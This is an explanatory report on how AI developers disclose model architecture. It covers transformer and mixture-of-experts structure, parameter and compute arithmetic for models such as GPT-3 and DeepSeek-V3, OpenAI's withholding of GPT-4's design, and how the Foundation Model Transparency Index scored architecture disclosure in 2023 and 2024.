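# Disclosure of model architecture by AI developers and its scoring in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

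## What a model's architecture is and what disclosing it reveals

An AI model's architecture is its overall structure, meaning its parts, how they connect and how data moves through them. When the American company OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the architecture only as a "Transformer-style model". That October, researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores leading developers on what they disclose about their models, including architecture. The index is meant to encourage developers to share more, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

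### The transformer

GPT-4, like almost every large language model, is a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a model for translating between languages.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a learned table, and the length of that list is the model's width. The lists pass through a stack of layers that each adjust them, and the model turns the final result into a probability for every token that could come next. The basic 2017 transformer had a width of 512 and two stacks of six layers, one for the sentence to translate and one for the translation. GPT-style models have a single stack.

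Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's list the block computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, converts the products into weights that add up to one, and gives the token the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as

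$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the conversion into weights and d_k is the length of a key. A pronoun can in this way pick up information from the noun it stands for. Several attention heads do the same thing side by side with different learned numbers; the 2017 model had eight per layer.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In the 2017 model, it multiplied the token's list of 512 numbers by a matrix to get 2,048 numbers, set any negative numbers to zero, and multiplied the result by another matrix to get back to 512. The learned numbers in all these matrices are the model's parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

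In 2020 OpenAI still routinely published these dimensions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Its table gives each version's parameter count, number of layers, width, number of attention heads and training settings. The largest version had 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 96 attention heads per layer.

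A reader can calculate the parameter count from those figures. Attention in GPT-3 uses four square matrices per layer, or 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward block expands each token's list of numbers to four times the width and shrinks it again, which takes another 8 × width². With a width of 12,288 and 96 layers, the total is 12 × 12,288² × 96, or 173.9 billion. The paper's exact figure is 174.6 billion, and nearly all of the difference is the table that turns tokens into numbers. The calculation also shows that two thirds of the parameters in the layers are in the feed-forward blocks.

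### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Doubling a dense model's parameters therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in arithmetic. Most or all of its layers contain many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. All tokens still use the same attention blocks. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS among MoE models.

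The name suggests specialists in law or chemistry, but an expert is just a feed-forward block, and the model learns in training which tokens go where. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

Here h is the token's list of numbers as it arrives at the layer. The router scores every expert, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs E_i(h), each multiplied by a weight g_i(h) that comes from that expert's score.

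The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) described a full-sized example in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3. Each MoE layer has 256 experts to choose from, and each expert has a learned list of numbers, the same length as the list that represents the token. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and converts the sum to a score between zero and one. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and their scores, rescaled to add up to one, become the weights. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. The first three of the model's 61 layers are dense, so each token goes through 58 separate selections, one in each MoE layer.

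Most tokens can go to a few experts while the others are barely used, which wastes parameters and hardware. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the correction if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The correction affects only which experts are selected, and the weights on their outputs still come from the original scores.

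*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the drawbacks of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models as operational rather than a matter of accuracy. Routing makes memory access irregular, and balancing the load across experts is itself a research problem.

### What DeepSeek-V3 costs to run

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has a total parameter count and an active parameter count, which is the number it uses to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and readers can calculate both figures from its published dimensions.

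The model's width is 7,168, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. A layer with 257 experts (256 plus the shared one) holds 11.3 billion parameters, which matches the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The 58 such layers hold 656 billion. Everything else, including attention, the routers, the three dense layers and the token tables, adds about 15 billion. However, each MoE layer runs only nine experts per token. Nine experts of 44 million parameters in each of 58 layers come to 23 billion, and nearly all of the remaining 15 billion are also used, for a total of about 37 billion per token.

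The nine experts that process each token in an MoE layer have an inner width of 2,048 each. Their combined inner width is 18,432, the same as that of the feed-forward block in the model's dense layers. A token therefore gets the same amount of feed-forward computation in every layer, but an MoE layer has almost 29 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense layer.

The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, because it may use any expert for the next token and so all of them must be loaded. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone take up 1,342 gigabytes, enough to require 17 processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes each. DeepSeek uses many more than that. Its smallest unit for reading prompts has 32 GPUs, and its smallest unit for generating text has 320. In the 320-GPU unit, each GPU holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the GPUs hold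 the shared expert and spare copies of the busiest ones. DeepSeek periodically updates which experts are copied, for example every ten minutes.

The computation needed to process a token depends on the number of active parameters. Brown and colleagues counted one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. The table applies both rules to DeepSeek-V3, to an imaginary dense model of the same total size, to GPT-3, and to Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model that DeepSeek used for comparison.

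| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB | 74 billion |
| Dense model of equal size | 671 billion | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 1,342 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 810 billion |
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 GB | 350 billion |

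A dense model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need the same memory and 18 times the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B needs less memory than DeepSeek-V3 but about 11 times the arithmetic.

These rules are rough. The figure of two operations leaves out the work attention does to compare tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues put that work at usually under 10% of the total for the models they analysed, and GPT-3 handled at most 2,048 tokens at a time. With very long texts, it makes up most of the total. DeepSeek (2026) reports that, for a text of a million tokens, its newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, despite having 49 billion active parameters to the older model's 37 billion. The larger model needs fewer operations because it compresses the record of earlier tokens that attention has to search.

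The active parameter count is also misleading in small models, because much of it can come from the token tables at the input and output, and looking up a row in the input table takes almost no arithmetic. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares a dense model and an MoE model, each with 1.01 billion total parameters. The MoE model has 302 million active parameters, but about 197 million of them are in the token tables, based on the dimensions given in the paper. The paper therefore warns against treating active parameters as equivalent to computation when comparing dense and MoE models.

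### Levels of disclosure

Developers' disclosures range from a one-word description to the release of the whole model. OpenAI's word for GPT-4, "Transformer", reveals very little. It applies equally well to GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, although GPT-3 has about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's parameters and needs almost five times as much arithmetic per token. Outsiders had to guess at the details of GPT-4. Within weeks, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) speculated that it was close to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, partly because a model of the size the paper guessed would otherwise have needed about 60 times the training text available for GPT-3.

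Google disclosed somewhat more in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes the models as "sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers". A reader learns that total and active parameters differ, so a large model may be fairly cheap to run. The description of the architecture doesn't give the number of layers, experts or parameters, so a reader can't estimate the cost. Even a leaked total parameter count would not help much, because the active share varies widely between MoE models. It is about 3% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and 28% in Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from the French company Mistral. Based on those examples, an MoE model with a trillion parameters could use anything from 30 to 280 billion of them per token.

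Even a few numbers, though, let a reader work out others. Mixtral has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, and it uses two of the eight experts in each layer. The 34 billion idle parameters must belong to the other six experts, so each expert has about 5.7 billion across all layers, and everything else has less than 2 billion. Such figures also let a reader catch mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns 5 billion parameters to Mixtral's attention and 5.25 billion to each expert, which would make 15.5 billion active parameters rather than the 13 billion it sets out to explain.

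A full specification gives the layers, width, heads, experts and parameter counts. For an MoE model, the expert details are essential. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, yet the newer model is more than twice as large, at 1.6 trillion parameters. Outsiders can use a full specification to work out a model's computing needs in detail. *LIMINAL* (2025) models how fast Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 can generate text from such dimensions. If the developer also discloses the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate the computation used in training from Brown and colleagues' count of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3's.

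Outsiders can also use a published architecture to build their own version of a model. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) trained models with the published architecture of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for experiments on memorisation. Training the version with 1.6 billion parameters took the equivalent of eight days on one modern GPU. A rebuilt model has the same structure as the original but different parameter values, so it may lack some of the original's quirks.

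Studying the original model requires open weights, meaning downloadable parameters. The files also reveal most of the architecture, though not all of it, because the dimensions of the matrices show the layers, the width and the number of experts. DeepSeek-V3's router has a row for each of 256 experts, but its shape doesn't show that the model routes each token to eight of them. That number comes from the accompanying settings and documentation. Researchers who have the weights can also run a model and record what happens inside it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts how often the routers of models such as GLM-4.7-Flash send tokens from different subject areas to each expert, then uses the counts to estimate how much computation remains after trimming the experts. An architecture specification alone would not allow this analysis, because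 the routes depend on the learned parameters.

Training data stays hidden at all of these levels unless the developer describes it separately. DeepSeek published both the specification and the weights of DeepSeek-V3, but described the data only in general terms, saying that it included more mathematics and programming than before and more languages besides English and Chinese. Brown and colleagues gave more detail about GPT-3. They listed five datasets with the size of each and its share of the training mix, 60% of which was filtered web text from the Common Crawl archive. However, they identified two of the five only as "Books1" and "Books2", without listing the books' titles. Such gaps have legal consequences. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the example of copyright, where outsiders can hardly assess which protected works a developer used without information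 about the data.

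## OpenAI's refusal to describe GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's 98-page report on GPT-4, published on 14 March 2023, has no table of dimensions like the one OpenAI had published for GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" and wrote that the report "contains no further details about the architecture (including model size)". It also withheld the hardware, the amount of computation, the training method and how it built the dataset. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and did not indicate which mattered more.

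In the same passage, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name the third parties or say when it would share the details.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept this promise, because private disclosures leave little public trace. The company did let some outside researchers use its models. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it had an application form, published criteria and a stated waiting time of four to six weeks. But being able to prompt a model doesn't reveal architectural details such as its number of layers. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, when the index's researchers asked OpenAI for a full report on GPT-4 in early 2024, the company's only new disclosure concerned the detection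 of machine-generated content. OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a detection tool because it wasn't accurate enough.

### How OpenAI explained the decision

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave most of the company's explanations for its secrecy. An hour after OpenAI announced GPT-4, he declined to tell MIT Technology Review how much bigger it was than its predecessor, saying, "It's pretty competitive out there" (*GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won't say why*, 2023).

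He went further the next day in an interview with The Verge, published as Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once it became easy to do great harm with such models. Fortune (2023) reported a similar forecast from him that limiting information about how models were made would become important for safety as they grew more capable.

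Six weeks later, an interviewer at Stanford asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he answered that capabilities were still too low for safety to be the reason and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He thought openness was good for weaker models because it kept power from concentrating in a few companies, but that it would be "obviously irresponsible" beyond some level of capability. He gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including handling the paperwork and rent and hiring technicians.

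So Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, saw safety mainly as a reason for future secrecy, although the technical report cites both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. He also tended to treat publishing research and open-sourcing models as the same thing. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong," and argued against open-sourcing powerful AI. But a company can publish a model's design without releasing its weights, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

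In 2022, OpenAI had been more open about its speech-recognition model Whisper, releasing the model's weights and many details of how it worked.

### The first critics

Many researchers objected that they could no longer treat OpenAI's publications as science. Marcus complained in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* that OpenAI and Microsoft had published two giant papers about a model without revealing its architecture or training set. In Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023), Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, called closed models "essentially dead-ends in science". She said that OpenAI could keep building on its own work but the wider community could not.

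In early April, Willison (2023) summarised a practical response proposed by Anna Rogers, a language-technology researcher. Reviewers often expect researchers to compare a new method with the best existing model, but Rogers proposed that reviewers could not require a comparison with a model that was neither open nor reasonably reproducible.

Others argued that secrecy could make the model less safe. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI was entitled to make a business decision but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI said that people needed to know a model's background to judge where it would fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

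Schmidt's objection was about training data, so a full description of the architecture would not have addressed it. Nor would it have addressed a suspicion, reported by Vincent, that OpenAI was hiding details to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted text. Sutskever replied that training data was itself technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Legal risk may explain some of the secrecy about data, but not why OpenAI would withhold the number of layers.

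Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the centralisation of power. She did not want individual companies to decide alone what to disclose. She wanted agreed practices and independent third parties to examine the risks.

### Would disclosure hurt the business?

AI developers have a commercial reason to keep a model's architecture secret, because a published specification shows competitors which design choices worked. A company that wants to build a model like GPT-4 must choose its depth, its width and, for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the number of experts, and bad choices waste expensive training runs. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that OpenAI was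 keeping the architecture closed "because what they've built is replicable". They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, among others, to match GPT-4 soon. If they were right, secrecy could give OpenAI only a temporary advantage.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses competitors' behaviour to argue for disclosure instead. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were satisfied by at least one of the ten developers scored in 2023, and 71 by more than one. For developers, the paper argues, disclosing what their competitors already disclose "is unlikely to cause serious damage to their business", even if it has some disadvantages.

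This argument is weak for architecture. Five developers received the point for architecture, but three of them, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had released their models' weights. The weights expose most of the architecture, so describing it revealed little more. Google and Anthropic are better precedents because they kept their weights closed, but neither received the point for model size. Their example suggests that a closed developer can describe its architecture in general terms without much harm to itself, but it is little evidence that one could do the same with a full specification.

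OpenAI also had more to lose from disclosure than its competitors did. Many people considered GPT-4 the strongest language model of 2023, and a leader's design is worth more to competitors than that of a company trying to catch up. A company that is behind may even gain from openness if it attracts users and outside developers. The index scores can't confirm this explanation, because they measure what companies disclosed and not what happened to their business afterwards.

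Other passages in the paper are more cautious. It lists basic details about methods, dependencies and feedback as examples of information that companies could release with little risk to competitiveness or safety, but it does not list architecture. It also concedes that a company that reveals much more than its competitors about its model's risks could suffer for it with investors or regulators, and that a rule for everyone would reduce this disadvantage. Such a rule would also help with architecture, but only in part, because the company with the best design would still give away the most.

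When researchers for the 2024 edition asked developers why they withheld particular information, some cited "trade secrets for model details". Developers also feared legal exposure over data, and some lacked energy figures because their computing providers had not supplied them. Large companies found it hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on a release. Developers must know a model's architecture to train it, so gathering the facts can't be much of an obstacle to disclosing it. The trade-secret explanation is therefore plausible, but it is the developers' own account, and the paper reports no estimate of how much disclosure would harm them.

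DeepSeek published the full design of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and its success the following month shook OpenAI's position and the stock market. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he favoured publishing more research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had been similarly blunt in rejecting the company's past openness.

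DeepSeek published its architecture and still became a serious competitor. Its success also shows that OpenAI's secrecy did not keep others from catching up, but it doesn't show how much sooner they would have done so if OpenAI had published GPT-4's specification.

### Would disclosure make AI more dangerous?

Publishing an architecture carries different risks from releasing weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run downloaded weights, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass on copies that the developer can't recall. Someone who has only the architecture must still collect the data and train the model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts the cost of building the most capable systems, such as GPT-4, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A specification is therefore almost useless to a lone criminal, though it may help a large company or a government a good deal.

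The best safety argument for keeping an architecture secret is therefore about races between well-funded developers. A better design lets a developer get more capability from the same computation. The MoE structure, for instance, avoids most of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need, though the dense model might be more capable. If the leading developer publishes such an improvement, careless competitors benefit as well as careful ones, and the leader has less time to test its next model before someone overtakes it. In the safety section of the GPT-4 report, OpenAI discussed a related concern it called "acceleration risk", which included the possibility that racing could lower safety standards.

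The safety and commercial arguments both depend on the fact that the information would help competitors, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a company's concern for safety from its self-interest. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of how open chatbots are, dismissed AI safety as a "pretext for closedness" because OpenAI's products were already doing harm. But a company can sell a harmful product and still be right that publishing its design would add to the harm. Sutskever's ranking of the two reasons is better evidence that safety was secondary in 2023.

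A stronger reply is that comparable designs are already public. OpenAI did not invent mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek has since published the specification of its very large DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who can afford to train a very large model now has a modern design to start from, so a description of GPT-4 would add little. The argument for secrecy is more convincing for a new idea known to only one developer, but even then it supports only a delay, perhaps just for the new part of the design.

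Critics also argue that outside researchers can find a model's faults only if they know how it works. Sutskever accepted part of this, telling Vincent, "If more people would study those models, we would learn more about them." How much an architecture description would help depends on the research. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), researchers can use a closed model to prove that some behaviour is possible, since one example is enough. To study the mechanisms inside a model, they need its weights and a full account of its architecture, and sometimes its training data or code.

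Several of the obstacles they describe would remain if a developer published only the architecture:

- Companies update and retire models. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from March to June 2023, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.
- A chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher can't tell which part produced an answer.
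- A fully closed model returns only text. Most methods for estimating its confidence in, say, a medical diagnosis require the probabilities behind the text.

An architecture description is most useful for explaining differences between models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reports that incomplete disclosure weakens comparisons between generations and reduces reproducibility and auditability. Without GPT-4's parameter count and structure, a researcher can't work out how much of its improvement over GPT-3 came from size. The review also finds that OpenAI's documentation has become more fragmented since GPT-4, with information spread over system cards, launch posts and model pages.

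The arguments for and against disclosure are both strongest for weights, because releasing them carries more risk of misuse than publishing an architecture alone and also allows much more research. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that a developer with a design worth protecting show it to independent auditors under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer should not choose the auditors, and the paper warns that audits are not always a good substitute for public disclosure. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023 to share details with outsiders, but left itself free to choose them.

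### Unconfirmed accounts of GPT-4's design

Detailed claims about GPT-4's architecture began to circulate about three months after its release. According to the undated web page *Got You*, the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz said in a June 2023 podcast interview that GPT-4 was an MoE model with eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. In July Patel and Wong published an account behind a paywall, and its details leaked onto Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin almost at once. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them as about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token.

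OpenAI has confirmed neither account, and in April 2026 *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* still described the architecture and parameter count as undisclosed. The Decoder took the July figures as confirmation of most of what Hotz and others had said. The totals agree, since eight times 220 billion and 16 times 111 billion are both nearly 1.8 trillion. But the two accounts may share a source, and they describe different models. If two experts process each token, Hotz's version uses 440 billion expert parameters per token and the July version uses 222 billion, so the July version would need roughly half as much arithmetic.

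Patel and Wong also offered an argument that doesn't rest on leaks alone. To generate a token, a model must read all its active parameters from memory. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so if it has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, producing 33 tokens a second requires reading 33 terabytes a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 processors can together read only about 27 terabytes a second. Yet Patel and Wong noted that OpenAI was generating text at human reading speed on the older A100 processors and charging just $0.06 per thousand tokens. They concluded that GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token.

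The reasoning is sound if GPT-4 really had more than a trillion parameters, but OpenAI had not disclosed that either. A smaller dense model could also have been fast and cheap. The conclusion also depends on how many processors OpenAI used together and whether its price covered its costs.

If the accounts are broadly right, OpenAI kept the outline of GPT-4's architecture secret for three or four months. Even an imperfect leak could help competitors, because they had engineers who could test whether the design worked, though they would still have had to find their own suitable training method and dataset. Academic researchers gained much less, since they could not treat either set of figures as established. If the accounts are wrong, OpenAI has kept the design secret far more successfully than its critics assumed, and much of what people have since written about GPT-4's size is mistaken.

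## Architecture scores in the index's first two editions, 2023 and 2024

The FMTI scores a developer's disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 32 concern what went into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 33 concern the model itself, and 35 concern how the developer distributes it and how people use it. A description of the architecture therefore counts as much as a policy on protecting user data.

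The index scores each developer on one flagship model. For v1.0, in October 2023, the researchers chose ten developers and their models, then searched for public information using a set procedure. Two researchers independently scored all 1,000 combinations of developer and indicator. They agreed on 85.2% and settled the other 148 by discussion, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The developers then had two weeks to contest their scores. All ten responded, and eight contested at least one score.

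Agreement of 85% is less impressive for yes-or-no questions, because two scorers would often agree by chance. The average developer scored 37 points, and two people who answered yes at random 37% of the time would agree on about 53% of the questions. The scorers did much better than that, but they still differed on about one score in seven. Both belonged to the team that ran the index, and a shared habit of reading an indicator loosely would not lower the agreement rate.

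### What earns the architecture point

Indicator 37 measures whether the developer discloses the model's architecture, in the usual sense of its overall structure. A developer gets the point for "any clear, though potentially incomplete, description".

That standard is easy to meet, since a developer doesn't have to give the number of layers or say whether the model is dense or an MoE model. A one-line summary earns the same single point as a full specification like DeepSeek's.

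Size is a separate indicator with a more exact standard. To earn the point, developers must disclose the number of parameters in each component to one significant figure, but they need not separate total from active parameters. DeepSeek could apparently have earned both points by calling DeepSeek-V3 a decoder-only transformer with 700 billion parameters, without disclosing that it is an MoE model.

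In the 2024 edition, a model could earn the architecture point with a description that would fit most GPT-style language models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the index, published a report on each developer that included the scorers' reasons. In *IBM*, the scorers awarded the point to Granite as a "single-component decoder-only Transformer with no retrieval module". In *Microsoft*, they awarded it to Phi-2 as "an autoregressive decoder-only Transformer". "Decoder-only" means that the model has a single stack of layers, and "autoregressive" means that it produces each token from the ones before it. A retrieval module would be a separate part that looks up documents.

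IBM had made the more useful disclosure that Granite is a dense model with 13 billion parameters. The scorers recorded this under size and didn't mention it in their reason for the architecture point.

The scorers used the same sentence about each model to award the points for both architecture and components. These two indicators measure nearly the same thing for a text model that consists of a single network. A developer could therefore earn two of the six points in the model basics group with a short phrase. The other four points cover input, output, size and central documentation.

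### The 2023 scores

Five of the ten developers in v1.0 earned the architecture point, and two earned the size point. The last column shows the percentages in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* converted to points.

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Architecture | Size | Model basics (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Open | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Open | Yes | Yes | 6 |
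| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | Yes | No | 5 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | Yes | No | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Closed | Yes | No | 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | No | No | 3 |
| Cohere | Command | Closed | No | No | 3 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Closed | No | No | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | No | No | 2 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Closed | No | No | 2 |

Open weights did not guarantee the point for size. Stability AI missed it even though anyone could count the parameters in the Stable Diffusion 2 files. This was probably because developers had to list each component separately, and an image generator combines several networks, such as one that processes the prompt and one that builds the picture.

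Model basics averaged 63%, the highest score among the index's 13 main areas. That average reflects the group's easy indicators more than disclosure of architecture. Two of the indicators, worth a third of the points, cover the types of input a model takes and the types of output it produces, such as text or images. Developers can hardly sell a model without telling customers this.

A developer's total score is an even less reliable indicator of its openness about architecture. OpenAI came third overall in 2023, behind Meta and Hugging Face, although it scored no points for components, size or architecture. It made up for this with full marks on capabilities and the highest score of any developer on usage policy.

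### Why PaLM 2 and Claude 2 scored and GPT-4 did not

The distinction between the closed models is hard to justify by how much information their developers disclosed. Google had described PaLM 2 as a transformer-based model trained with a mixture of objectives, and Anthropic had written that its Claude models use a transformer architecture. Neither description is more informative than OpenAI's "Transformer-style model".

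Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) justifies GPT-4's zero for architecture by quoting OpenAI's refusal to give further details. It uses the same refusal to justify at least 15 zeros, including those for components and size. The scorers also knew about OpenAI's short description of the model, because the report quotes it to explain the score for data licences. The description says that the model learned to predict the next token in a document.

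OpenAI's description is close to the one that earned Microsoft a point. A model that predicts the next token is autoregressive in the relevant sense, so Microsoft's description adds only the term "decoder-only". That detail is useful, but many readers would have assumed it about a GPT model anyway.

The scorers cited OpenAI's refusal as the reason for GPT-4's zero, which suggests that OpenAI lost the point partly because it was explicit about withholding information. The zero also has a reasonable defence that the scorers did not give. The index's definition of architecture includes how components fit together and how data moves through the model. GPT-4 accepts images as well as text, and OpenAI did not explain how images enter the model. PaLM 2, Claude 2, Granite and Phi-2 handle only text, so a short description covers more of their structure. OpenAI therefore left out more of what the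 indicator covers.

The 2023 result therefore depends on how much detail the scorers required. If any mention of a transformer had been enough, GPT-4 would also have scored, bringing the count to at least six of ten. If they had required figures such as the number of layers, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 would have lost their points, leaving at most the three developers with open weights. "Half of developers disclose their architecture" is a fair summary of the published scores, but it overstates what outsiders could learn about the closed models.

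### The 2024 scores

For v1.1, in May 2024, the researchers kept the 100 indicators and their thresholds but stopped searching for the information themselves. They asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Developers could include unpublished information if they let the researchers publish it. Two researchers again scored each developer on each indicator, and they agreed on 85.3% of the 1,400 scores. The developers then discussed the scores with the researchers by email and video call over several weeks.

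The average score for model basics rose from 63% in 2023 to 89% in 2024. The table gives each developer's points, calculated from the published percentages and the changes between editions. "Probably" marks architecture scores inferred from the totals.

| Developer | Flagship model in 2024 | Model basics, 2023 | Model basics, 2024 | Architecture in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
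| Amazon | Titan Text Express | 2 | 5 | Probably yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 4 | 3 | Probably no |
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 4 | 5 | Probably yes |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | – | 6 | Yes |
| IBM | Granite | – | 5 or 6 | Yes |
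| Mistral | Mistral 7B | – | 5 or 6 | Probably yes |
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | – | 5 or 6 | Probably yes |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | – | 5 or 6 | Probably yes |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | – | 5 or 6 | Probably yes |

The 14 developers could earn 84 points in total, so a rounded score of 89% means they earned 75. The eight returning developers earned 40 of those points, so the six new ones earned 35 of a possible 36. At most one new developer can therefore have missed the architecture point.

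By arithmetic alone, between nine and 13 of the 14 developers earned the architecture point in 2024. Google and Amazon each missed only one point in the group of indicators that includes architecture. That point was probably for model size, because neither had published a parameter count for its model, so both probably earned the architecture point. This makes the likely total 11 or 12, compared with five of ten developers in 2023.

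Anthropic was the only returning developer whose model basics score fell. Claude 3 takes text and images, produces text, and has a published model card. Those facts account for all three of Anthropic's points (input, output and documentation), so the point it lost was almost certainly for architecture. Anthropic may have described Claude 3 less fully than Claude 2, or the scorers may have judged similar wording more strictly. Claude 3 was a new model, so the lower score does not mean that Anthropic withdrew anything it had said about Claude 2.

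OpenAI's score did not change. The company again submitted GPT-4, and the scorers again gave it points only for input, output and documentation.

### How much of the increase was new disclosure

The average for model basics rose by 26 percentage points, partly because the two editions covered different companies. Cohere and Inflection, which had earned half the available points in 2023, declined to take part in 2024. The other eight developers averaged 67% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. Six newcomers averaged 97%, which raised the overall 2024 average to 89%. About 17 points of the rise thus came from the returning developers and the other nine from the change in participants.

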